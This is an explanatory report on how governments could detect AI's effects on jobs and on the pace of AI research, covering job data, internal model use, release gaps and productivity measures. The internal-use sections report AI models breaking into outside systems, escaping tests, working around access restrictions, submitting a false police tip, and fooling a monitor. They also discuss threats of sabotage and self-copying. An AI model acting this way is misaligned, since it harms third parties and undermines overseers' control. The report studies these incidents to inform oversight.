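Job advertisements respond quickly because a firm can stop advertising on the day it decides not to hire. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that postings at the end of 2025 were 6% above their February 2020 level. About 4% of postings in December mentioned AI, compared with nearly 45% of those in data and analytics. The share of postings that mention AI measures demand for people who work with AI, not how many jobs AI has replaced.

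Job postings can also change quickly for unclear reasons. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) compares postings for the most and least exposed occupations. The gap between them narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in the September edition. Hiring for exposed jobs might have recovered, but such a large, quick change could also be noise. AI may also be making postings a weaker signal, because it makes them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers now post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

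The federal WARN Act requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure, which makes these notices a leading indicator of job losses. The notices list how many people will lose their jobs, but employers need not disclose whether AI is the cause.

The recruitment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts. Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts they announced in 2025, or less than 5%. The true number could be lower, because a company may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient than admit that it hired too many people or lost customers. It could also be higher, because some companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

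When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, it told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that the company needed to be leaner. Two days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were not really driven by AI, "not right now at least", and attributed them to company culture. A tally of AI layoffs could include all 14,000 or none, depending on which statement it was based on.

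Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) built the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* with California's employment department, using claims for unemployment benefits rather than asking employers about causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that this work found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations. The method covers job losses of any size, but like layoff notices, it misses people firms never hired.

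### Proposals for earlier indicators

#### Sharing company data

The Yale researchers want AI companies to release usage data in a way that protects users' privacy, according to Datamation. One way to do this is the method used in OpenAI's study, which compared how people in different occupations used ChatGPT. Its researchers combined usage and employment data inside a secure system that showed them only totals for groups of at least 100 people. A statistical agency could combine such totals from several companies, so that customers who switched from one to another would not look like new users.

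AI companies might object that totals by industry would reveal who their customers are, and users might object to any analysis of their conversations. Combining data from more users would better protect both companies and users, but it would also hide more detail. If an agency published results only for industries with many users, it could miss automation that began in a few firms.

Voluntary sharing can also stop without warning. ADP had provided payroll data to the Federal Reserve since 2018 but stopped in 2025, according to press reports, soon after a Fed governor mentioned the data in a speech. An agency that built an indicator on such an arrangement would need a contract or law guaranteeing continued access. The risk of losing a source is one good reason for policymakers to be cautious about using new ones, though Coyle argues that most are too cautious.

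Governments could also improve records they already collect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every job, be collected often, and include each worker's age and occupation. American employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states do not ask for the worker's occupation. Adding it would bring these records closer to the Danish registers. Employers would have to classify every job, which would be a lot of work at first, especially for small firms without payroll software.

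#### Reporting AI-related layoffs

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require listed companies, federal agencies and some private companies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or begun to retrain, and how many positions they had left unfilled, substantially because of AI. The department would publish the results. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

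Including unfilled positions is sensible, given evidence that firms are adjusting through hiring, but their number is the hardest to report. Suppose a company planned to hire 100 graduates but hired 80 after its sales fell and it bought an AI tool. Managers may not know how many of the 20 missing jobs are due to AI, and could defend any answer from zero to 20. Quarterly reports would also add costs for companies that had to trace the cause of every staffing decision.

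In March 2025, New York added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to the job cuts. Employers that tick it must name the technology, such as AI or robots. The form covers smaller firms than the federal one and requires 90 days' notice. The box adds almost no burden, but no employer ticked it in the first months. Officials cannot tell from the form whether AI had caused none of those layoffs or employers did not want to say so.

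#### Government monitoring units

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor to produce regular analyses of AI's effects on jobs. Britain announced a similar body, the AI and the Future of Work Unit, in January 2026. Such units could compare records of payrolls, payments, AI usage and benefit claims and investigate discrepancies, which no single data provider does.

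A monitoring unit's value will depend on whether it gets new data. A unit that relied only on published surveys would face the same delays as everyone else. With access to payroll records, it could request monthly figures on hiring by age and occupation, which firms can report without deciding whether AI was responsible. The unit could then compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI itself, adjusting for interest rates or education in the same way each time.

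## How AI is used inside companies before release and what traces it leaves

A developer's own staff often work with a new model for weeks or months before it has customers, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Payment and usage records begin only once the model has customers, so anyone relying on them would miss the period in which it could first speed up AI research.

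### From training to announcement

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful example because the company published some of the dates in its *System Card* (2026). The document covers the model's abilities and risks in more than 240 pages.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | Who knew of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Early signs of very strong capabilities | Staff involved in training |
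| Review before internal use | 24-hour check of the model's behaviour | Reviewers and managers |
| Internal use | From 24 February 2026 | Staff in general |
| Outside testing | Before the announcement | Chosen testers, including government organisations |
| Announcement | 7 April 2026 | The public, although only partner organisations could use it |
| General release | None | |

The first two entries in the last column are inferences from Anthropic's account of the process. The company had not previously held such a review before widespread internal use. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's computer systems.

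Some government officials knew of Mythos Preview before the public did, because Anthropic let outside groups test it for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons development and loss of human control. But these tests measure what a model can do, not how many of the developer's researchers rely on it or for what. A government would need that information to detect faster AI research.

The order of these stages matters for safety as well as detection. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, criticises the usual practice of concentrating safety tests just before public release. Such tests can come too late, because a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it is released. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging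 research or copying itself to outside computers. Testing just before release suits products such as cars and medicines, which mainly endanger the people who use them.

METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to disclose such capabilities even in models they have not released. It also argues that people need to know what AI can do to prepare for it. For example, people are harder to fool with a shocking fake picture if they know that AI can produce photorealistic images of any scene. METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection against theft, and it does not ask companies to announce every capability immediately.

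Anthropic's 24-hour review partly met METR's request. It took place before widespread internal use, but it examined whether the model would behave safely on company systems, while METR had asked for tests of what malicious people could do with a model.

### How long release gaps have been

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, 42 days before the public learned of it. Maheshwari and colleagues put the period at "at least six weeks", and smaller groups may have used the model earlier. Anthropic decided against a general release, so the release gap was longer still. It gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

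Another internal model became publicly known because it had broken into a real company's systems during a test, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic had halted all such tests on 23 July, so the model existed by then. On 9 September, Anthropic still identified it only as an internal research model, roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. The model had existed for at least 48 days without a public name. It is unknown how much the company's researchers used it, so this period may not correspond to a release gap.

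On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported results from an unreleased model, which may or may not have been the same one. Anthropic had used it over "the past few months" to find critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. If "few" means three, the gap was about three months and still growing.

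Three cases from one company are too few to establish a typical gap. They are also a selected sample, since each became known because Anthropic chose to publish it, and a model that a company used heavily but never mentioned would be missing. An average of the known figures would also tend to be too low, because an observer can count only the time elapsed so far for gaps that are still open.

The start of a gap is also hard to define. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies can change internal systems continuously, because no customers need a stable version. Anthropic's staff began with an early version of Mythos Preview, but most published evaluations describe the final one. If the early version was much weaker, the company had the announced level of capability for less than six weeks.

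### Why internal use is hard to see

Once a company releases a model, users complain about its faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Internal use produces none of this. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know what to investigate but can get it only by investigating. Some laws now require limited reports on internal use, but regulators in other industries see far more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants who can see monitoring data live, and drug companies must submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before the trials begin.

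Even a later public release may not show what the internal system could do. Developers often use versions of the same model with fewer safeguards than the public one, and may give them wider permissions, such as to read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. An outsider who tests the released model could measure its general ability and still underestimate how much research it had done for its developer.

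The national accounts don't separate internal AI use from a company's other research and costs, and measured output can fall when internal use grows. Suppose a developer moves some of its chips from serving customers to running its own experiments and gives up $1 billion of sales. The chips cost $600 million to run either way. If statisticians count the experiments as investment, they value them at that $600 million cost, so the developer's measured output falls by $400 million. If they treat the experiments as an ordinary operating expense, it falls by the full $1 billion.

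### Events that stayed unknown for months

Companies can also be slow to learn what their own models have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach protected data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

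In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, offering possible information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). According to the timeline in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company therefore took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The notification email had gone to a spam folder.

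Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | 9 September |
| Three other models broke into the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
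| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

In the cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the exercises knew that a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations in the second row before it published its July report, and says that neither had noticed the intrusion.

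Most of the delay in the second row arose because nobody was looking. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days later and found all three of its incidents within a day, although the earliest dated from April.

The first review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January incident. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR to examine, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. No staff could read that many, so the company depends on automated checks, which can also fail. When Anthropic tried a new type of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as simulated.

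These incidents are imperfect evidence about secret internal use. They happened during tests, and Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. They should also have been easier for outsiders to detect than AI research inside a company, because the models acted on other people's systems. But Anthropic's staff did not know about the incidents, whereas many employees would know if a new model were doing much of their research. Outsiders might learn of such use sooner if employees talked or the company disclosed it.

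### Indirect traces

Data centres are hard to hide, so outsiders can estimate a company's computing capacity from its power supply, building permits and chip purchases. That capacity sets an upper limit on how much AI work the company could be doing, but doesn't show what the work is for. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model, and its revenue suggests that customers use between 60,000 and 80,000. The remaining chips could be running 20,000 to 40,000 copies for research, but the company could also be using them to train a new model or leaving them idle. The high estimate of customer use is only a third above the low one, but the high estimate of spare capacity is twice the low one. Outsiders also can't tell from these figures which model is running.

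Hiring is a weaker sign. A developer whose AI can do the work of junior engineers might advertise fewer junior engineering jobs, but it might instead hire more people because its business is growing. A fall in hiring could also mean the company is short of money.

Senior staff sometimes describe internal use openly. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. They also cite the goals of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such statements are good evidence that a company uses AI heavily or intends to, but poor evidence of how much faster research has become, because the share of code written by AI does not measure research progress and executives have reasons to impress investors and recruits. Employees can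 also be sincerely wrong. In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions that did not hold up when colleagues examined them.

Leaks can reveal what a company would prefer to hide, but they are irregular and usually incomplete. A leaked model name or test score shows little about how staff use the model, and the absence of leaks shows even less because the company may keep secrets well.

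Published results are more reliable when others can check them. The October post describes attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and the makers of that software can confirm whether the flaws were real. Such results set a minimum for what an unreleased model can do. But the company chooses which results to publish and when, and success at finding software flaws is only indirect evidence of a model's value for AI research.

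If a new model is far better than the last, outsiders can conclude that the developer had that advantage throughout the release gap, but only after the gap has closed. They also can't tell from the jump in capability what caused it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend and attributed them to factors other than AI speeding up the research. Outsiders who saw only the improved scores could not have checked that explanation.

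#### What an outsider could have inferred in March 2026

By 17 March 2026, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for three weeks, but the company's latest risk report discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Someone with no inside information could still have estimated the chance that a stronger model was already in use.

Suppose an outsider assumed that Anthropic announced a major model every 13 weeks, after using it internally for six weeks. On a randomly chosen day, the chance that a new model was in use but not yet announced would be 6/13, or 46%. If the outsider then noticed a trace, such as an unusual remark by an employee, that was twice as likely when such a model existed, the odds would double from 6:7 to 12:7, raising the probability to 63%. Even with this weak trace, much of the estimate comes from the assumed release pattern.

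The outsider could also have guessed how far ahead the internal model was. If internal models are g months ahead of public ones and a measure of capability doubles every D months, then

internal capability / public capability = 2^(g/D)

Six weeks is about 1.4 months. If capability doubled every four months, the internal model would be about 1.3 times as capable by this measure. If it doubled every month, the ratio would be about 2.6, so much more capability would go unseen in the same six weeks.

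An outsider who assumed that progress would follow the trend would probably have underestimated Mythos Preview, which was above it. The outsider could reasonably have suspected that Anthropic had a stronger model, but could not have inferred from the calculation that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. The method works best when progress is steady, and early warning is least needed then.

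### Pressure to release

Internal use might not stay hidden for long, because companies have strong reasons to sell their best models. A developer that holds one back loses revenue while its rivals catch up, and it still has to pay for the chips. The six weeks before Mythos Preview was announced are also short compared with the years economists took to recognise faster productivity growth in the 1990s. If that interval is typical, internal use adds little to the delay in detecting an economic transition, although it could matter much more for detecting faster AI research.

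Companies also like to publicise their advances. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time published a system card for a model it did not plan to release generally, and in October it published results from a model that customers could not use. One disclosure can also prompt others, as OpenAI's did in July. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months, and it now issues separate reports on model behaviour more often.

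Competition can also strengthen the incentive to keep a model internal. If chips are scarce, using them to serve customers leaves fewer for experiments. A company well ahead of its rivals would feel less pressure to release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for a different reason, the danger of its hacking abilities. The delay between internal use and release could therefore lengthen as models become more dangerous, even if every developer wanted to sell them.

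Companies are also more likely to publicize that a model exists than how they use it. A company can attract customers by announcing that its new model finds flaws in browsers. It gains much less from publishing how many experiments the model runs each week or which research decisions staff have handed to it, and competitors could learn from those details.

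## How AI's effect on the speed of AI research could be measured and reported

A government that wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI research would find a single number from each frontier developer very useful. Officials could compare companies, follow the number from quarter to quarter and decide in advance at what level to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, already describes such a level: AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The number officials would want is the research speedup:

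research speedup = pace of progress with AI assistance / pace of progress without it

No company can reliably calculate how much AI speeds up its research. Nobody can observe how fast the work would go without AI, because no frontier developer runs a second research department that does not use it. Research progress also has no agreed unit, since a better test score and a new training method are hard to add together. Finally, research advances faster when a company buys more chips or hires more people, so a faster pace alone does not show that AI helped.

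Companies therefore report what they can count. The table below orders evidence from least to most relevant to the speedup. The more relevant evidence is generally harder to collect.

| Type of evidence | Example | Why it may not match research progress |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money spent on AI agents | Agents can run for hours and produce nothing useful |
| Activity | Code written, experiments run | Extra experiments may test weaker ideas |
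| Task success | Share of assigned tasks that agents finish | The tasks they cannot do may hold everything up |
| Progress | Growth in models' capabilities | Chips, staff and new methods also contribute |

### Fourteen possible measures

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures in four groups.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks; AI compared with people and with mixed teams; how often safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for behaviour its developers did not intend; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score |
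| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; distribution of computing power; capital share of research spending; actions AI may take without human approval |

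Several of these measures concern people's ability to supervise AI research, not its speed. The closest to a direct measure of progress is the fall in the computing power needed for a given score. If this year's methods reach last year's score with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. But a company may have to train extra models to measure this well, and a doubling does not show whether AI or human researchers found the improvements.

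Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures are lagging indicators and could also change little just before a large acceleration. For example, if AI had automated everything except choosing research directions, automating that too could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the figures.

### Four figures a government could ask for

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. They suggest reporting AI's part in high-stakes decisions, the distribution of computing power and the capital share of spending. They also suggest reporting subversion incidents, which bear more on safety than on speed. They recommend that companies track researchers' time, a figure governments could also use.

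#### AI use in high-stakes decisions

A company would survey the people who make decisions such as whether to launch a large training run, how to divide computing power between teams or whether to release a model. For each decision, they would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that staff adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI's help was and describe any checks made on it.

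Companies could add these questions to the forms on which managers already approve training runs. Chan and colleagues still rate the feasibility as low to moderate, because each company would first have to define what counts as a high-stakes decision. The answers would also be subjective, and researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. Heavy use of AI might lead to worse decisions and so fail to speed up progress. The information is highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy.

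#### Distribution of computing power

This figure shows how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, testing, internal use of finished models and service to customers. If AI takes over more research, the computing power used by internal agents should grow faster than the amount used to serve customers. Suppose internal agents use 10 units and customers use 50, and a year later internal agents use 40 and customers use 100. Customer use has doubled, so general growth would explain a doubling of internal use, but internal use has quadrupled.

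Companies already track their chips closely, so they would mainly need to sort computing jobs into categories. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate to high. Companies might define the categories differently, and customer demand also affects the ratio. The data is highly sensitive because competitors could learn how much computing power a company has and how productively the company uses it.

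Events unrelated to automation can also change the figures abruptly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. In the reinforcement learning work (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models.

#### Capital share of research spending

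The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research costs × 100

If a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 75%. If it then spends another $3 billion on computing to run research agents, the share rises to 86%. The measure's main weakness is that the share would rise just as much if the company spent that money on one larger training run. Prices also affect the share. If the price of computing halved, the original 75% would fall to 60% with no change in how anyone worked.

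The ratio is highly feasible to measure because companies already record these costs for budgets and taxes. Chan and colleagues rate its sensitivity as moderate, since it shows how a company divides its spending but not its methods. They suggest reading it together with the distribution of computing power, which would show whether the extra money went to agents or to training.

#### Researchers' time

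Software would classify what is on researchers' screens and report the average share of time they spend on each activity, such as writing code, designing experiments or checking an AI's work. A shift from writing code to directing and reviewing agents would be strong evidence of automation.

Feasibility is moderate, because companies would have to build the software and deal with employees' objections to surveillance. The software would miss thinking done away from a computer, and an hour spent reviewing AI output may take more effort than an hour of coding. A change in company priorities could also shift the averages. Sensitivity is low to moderate and rises with the level of detail.

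### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives unusually detailed figures up to mid-August. A follow-up with the same main title, published on 18 November 2026, updates some of them.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Daily AI use by the median researcher, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (November report) |
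| Agent-workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June) | 3.1 (mid-August) |
| Unaided success on tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |

The spending figures measure an input, namely what the AI use would have cost a customer, so staff who switched to a higher-priced model would appear to use more AI even if they gave it the same work. Use is also very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, and that by November the heaviest users had reached $23,000.

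The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays also measures input. OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running and divided it into eight-hour days. One agent left running day and night for each researcher would give a figure of 3.0. A slower model would raise the figure even if it produced the same work. Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objected that OpenAI had not shown that the extra running time produced a matching amount of research.

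OpenAI reports that each active experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025. Its computing power had also grown significantly, so the company says it cannot attribute the increase to agents alone. Researchers were also asking for less technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because agents now solved many of the problems.

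#### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI measured task success by having an AI system review agents' sessions, estimate how long a person would have needed and judge whether the agent had succeeded. In the September report, it left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can make the reported success rate much too high or too low. If agents clearly succeed at 30 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 35 and leave 35 uncertain, the reported rate is 30/65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

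The rise from 23% to 46% also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. In the November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing the code that serves models. If one third of tasks were monitoring and two thirds were writing serving code, the combined rate would be 43%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 61%, even though the agents had not improved at either. OpenAI reported a notable increase in monitoring work between January and August. Researchers may also have begun to delegate harder tasks, which would make the agents' improvement larger than the measured rise.

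Research that depends on judgement is harder to score, and agents may be weakest at it. High-level planning was a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI. METR, the evaluation organisation, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

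### Anthropic's staff survey

A company can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that about 130 staff polled on Slack put their productivity gain at about fourfold on average. The average was a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers. For answers of 2, 2 and 16, the ordinary mean is 6.7 and the geometric mean is 4.

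Anthropic said it took the result seriously but did not conclude that its research was advancing four times as fast. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

The meaning of "fourfold" is unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers a strong interpretation, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one hour without it. The essay argues that this gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and that a gain of about fivefold would double the speed of progress. But its author thinks the true productivity gain was closer to 1.55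 times.

Estimates can differ widely even within one company. In February 2026, 16 Anthropic employees estimated how much Claude Opus 4.6 increased their own productivity, giving answers that ranged from 1.3-fold to 8-fold and averaged 2.5-fold. That month, chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20% in total. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing the overall effect rather than individual productivity.

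### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, while coding now takes 8% of the original time:

speedup = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1 / (0.6 + 0.08) ≈ 1.5

If coding takes 40% of a project's time, AI that wrote all the code instantly would speed up the project by a factor of only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Faster coding alone could double the project's pace only if coding had originally taken at least half of the time.

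The answer also depends on whether the company measures the 40% before or after its researchers start using AI. In this example, coding takes 40% of their time before the speedup and 12% after it (0.08/0.68). If coding instead takes 40% of their time now, with AI already in use, the same work without AI would take 0.6 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 times as long. Researchers asked how long today's work would take without AI could therefore answer 2.6 times as long, while those asked how much AI speeds up the work they used to do could answer 1.5 times.

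The larger figure includes work that nobody would have done without AI. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without it but is not very important to the project. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees counted such work in their answers and so overestimated their gains.

Limited computing power may reduce the speedup further, since researchers who write code faster still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. A simple model is

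progress = L^a × C^(1−a)

Here L is research labour, including the help it gets from AI, C is computing power, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. If a is 0.5 and computing power stays the same, labour that is 1.5 times as productive makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

The same formula shows how far apart Anthropic's and Redwood Research's estimates are. Redwood converts a fourfold gain into 1.75 times faster progress, which implies that a is about 0.4. Anthropic's estimate implies that doubling the speed of progress takes a 40-fold gain, which would make a about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would then make progress only 1.3 times faster. People who accept the same survey result could therefore still disagree about whether it implies a modest or a dramatic acceleration.

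These calculations treat bottlenecks as fixed, but companies can respond to them. They could move staff from coding to designing experiments, or choose ideas that need more code and fewer chips. AI could also help with the remaining 60% of the work or make experiments cheaper to run. The calculation for coding alone would then understate the eventual speedup.

### Self-reports and controlled trials

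In the first half of 2025, METR compared developers' impressions of AI with measured times. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them roughly a fifth faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

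If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain in the same proportion as the developers in the trial, their fourfold figure would fall to about 2.7. This correction is not reliable, because the trial involved different people and much weaker models. But the trial shows that skilled developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the trial probably understates the gains.

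Developers who expected AI to help them most were often unwilling to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long the task had taken.

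As AI becomes more useful, this kind of trial becomes harder to run, and it could fail just when a government most needs the result. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Developers would be less able to leave out the tasks AI does best, but the tasks would be less like their normal work.

Surveys can still be used when trials can no longer produce reliable results, and better questions can reduce their bias. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but the median estimate of how much it raised the value of that work was a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. The median estimate for March 2025 was a factor of 1.3, although the first trial had found a slowdown in about the same period. METR's employees, who knew about that trial, reported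 smaller gains than any other group.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was not representative. METR also checked seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value AI added. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or staff who study productivity.

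Small surveys are also easy to misreport. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer about Opus 4.6 as a "no". METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe, but mostly because of other evidence. It thought the survey was too small and too poorly framed to show much.

### Measuring progress directly

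The closest thing to a single number so far comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

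METR based its public case on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

A doubled pace may reflect a research speedup of less than two, because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If the pace without AI's contribution would have been 1.2 times the old one, the speedup was 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But it thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

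AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI automating research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. A government that treated every acceleration as a sign of automated research could be misled by the arrival of a new kind of model.

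Measuring progress also takes time. The faster trend in METR's analysis began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate on 5 November 2026, about 13 months later. Anthropic released some estimates of its own in between. Outsiders who used only public models would have found the change harder to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that results from public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that results from internal models rule this out.

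### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can test released models and use professional profiles to estimate how many researchers a company has, but they need the company's help to check most of the other figures. Financial auditors could compare the capital share with the company's accounts, and an independent organisation could run the staff survey. Checking task success would require access to a random sample of agents' sessions, including those the company classed as uncertain.

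Even when an outside assessor has access to a company's evidence, the public may be unable to check the result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know that stronger evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

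A company could also change the impression its figures give without reporting anything false.

| Figure | To make AI's effect look larger | To make it look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on agents | Use list prices | Use the company's own computing costs |
| Task success | Leave out uncertain outcomes | Count them as failures |
| Computing power used by agents | Include agents that monitor training | Count those agents as part of training |
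| Staff survey | Ask about speed on today's tasks | Ask about the value of all work |
| Pace of progress | Compare with a slow period | Leave out unreleased models |

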